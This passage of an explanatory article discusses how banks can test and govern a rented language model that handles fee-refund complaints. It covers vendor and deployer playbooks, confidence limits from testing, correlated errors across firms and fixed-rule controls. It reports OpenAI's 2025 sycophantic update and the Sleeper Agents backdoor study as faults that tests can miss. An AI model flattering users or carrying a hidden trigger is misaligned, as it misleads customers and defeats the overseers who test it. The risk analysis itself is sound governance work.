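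One member suggested separate playbooks for developers and deployers because the two face different problems. The idea suits the complaints assistant. The developer's playbook could cover dated versions, notice of changes, test results and known failures. The deployer's could cover how to build a set of test letters, when to rerun the tests, and who has the authority to switch the assistant off. In reply, the workshop lead mentioned model scorecards, which could connect the two playbooks if the deployer's tests began with the failures the developer had listed.

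The American trade groups make a similar distinction and cite Colorado's new law on automated decisions. From January 2027, the law will require developers of systems that materially influence important decisions to tell operators about the training data, known limitations, proper use and material updates. Operators will have to notify consumers, keep records and offer human review. The law would reduce the problem of silent updates for some lending systems, though probably not for a tool that only handles complaints about fees.

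The consortium's views are not official policy. In June, its co-chairs said they would combine the workshops' results in a final publication later in 2026.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

One reason to rely on tests is that the alternatives are weak. A bank can't trace the features of a rented model, and the model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A test on 3,000 past letters directly measures how often the assistant treats customers correctly. The bank can compare the result with the performance of its own staff, who also make mistakes and can't always accurately explain their decisions.

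Tests are especially informative when mistakes are frequent enough to count, quickly discovered and easy to reverse. Refunds of small fees largely meet these conditions. Staff can review a sample of decisions each week, and the bank can repay customers the assistant wrongly refused.

Rare failures are harder to exclude. If the bank tests 3,000 independent letters and finds no serious errors, the calculation used for camera landings gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. A bank that receives a million letters a year could still make up to about 1,000 serious errors. This figure holds only if future letters resemble the test letters and the model stays the same, so the bank has to repeat the test after every update.

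The tests may omit the conditions that would expose a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had looked good in automated evaluations and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. An assistant with this fault might grant refunds to whoever complained most confidently, and a test set of calm, factual letters would not reveal it.

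Somebody could also plant a fault in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers created it for the experiment, and no bank is known to have bought such a model. But a tester who did not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without finding the behaviour, and a buyer who cannot see the training data cannot search it for the source.

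Many banks also depend on the same few models. Members of the consortium's workshop on contagion warned that related errors could spread slowly across firms and become apparent only when someone compared the firms' errors. Each bank might see a rise in wrong refusals too small to distinguish from chance, while the combined figures would show it clearly. Members of another workshop suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs, which could make such comparisons possible.

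Explanations do not remove these risks, but they can help a bank decide what to test. If a vendor finds an internal feature that responds to a customer's tone, the bank can test polite and angry versions of the same letter. The bank cannot search for such features, so it depends on the vendor to report them. At the February meeting, one member thought that errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. A bank that rents its model could monitor the prompt, the search and the payments this way, but not the neural network.

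The consortium's discussions include some ways to limit the damage from untested conditions, even when nobody can explain the failure. Firms can separate the model's output from the system that acts on it, so that fixed rules decide what the assistant can do. The bank might let it approve refunds of up to £20 and send every other case to staff. The workshop on unusual uses of AI proposed a sequence for handling failures: identify the type, detect it from observable signals, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls chosen in advance. For example, a bank might stop automatic refusals if their weekly rate doubled.

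Testing cannot meet every legal duty, however. An American lender that refuses someone credit has to give the specific reasons, and a test result such as 99% accuracy does not provide them. A bank could still use a language model in lending for a narrower task, such as extracting income and existing debts from an applicant's documents. Staff could check the figures against the originals, and a scorecard could make the decision. Errors in the extracted figures would be easy to find, and the reasons in the refusal letter would come from the scorecard, which the bank can interpret.
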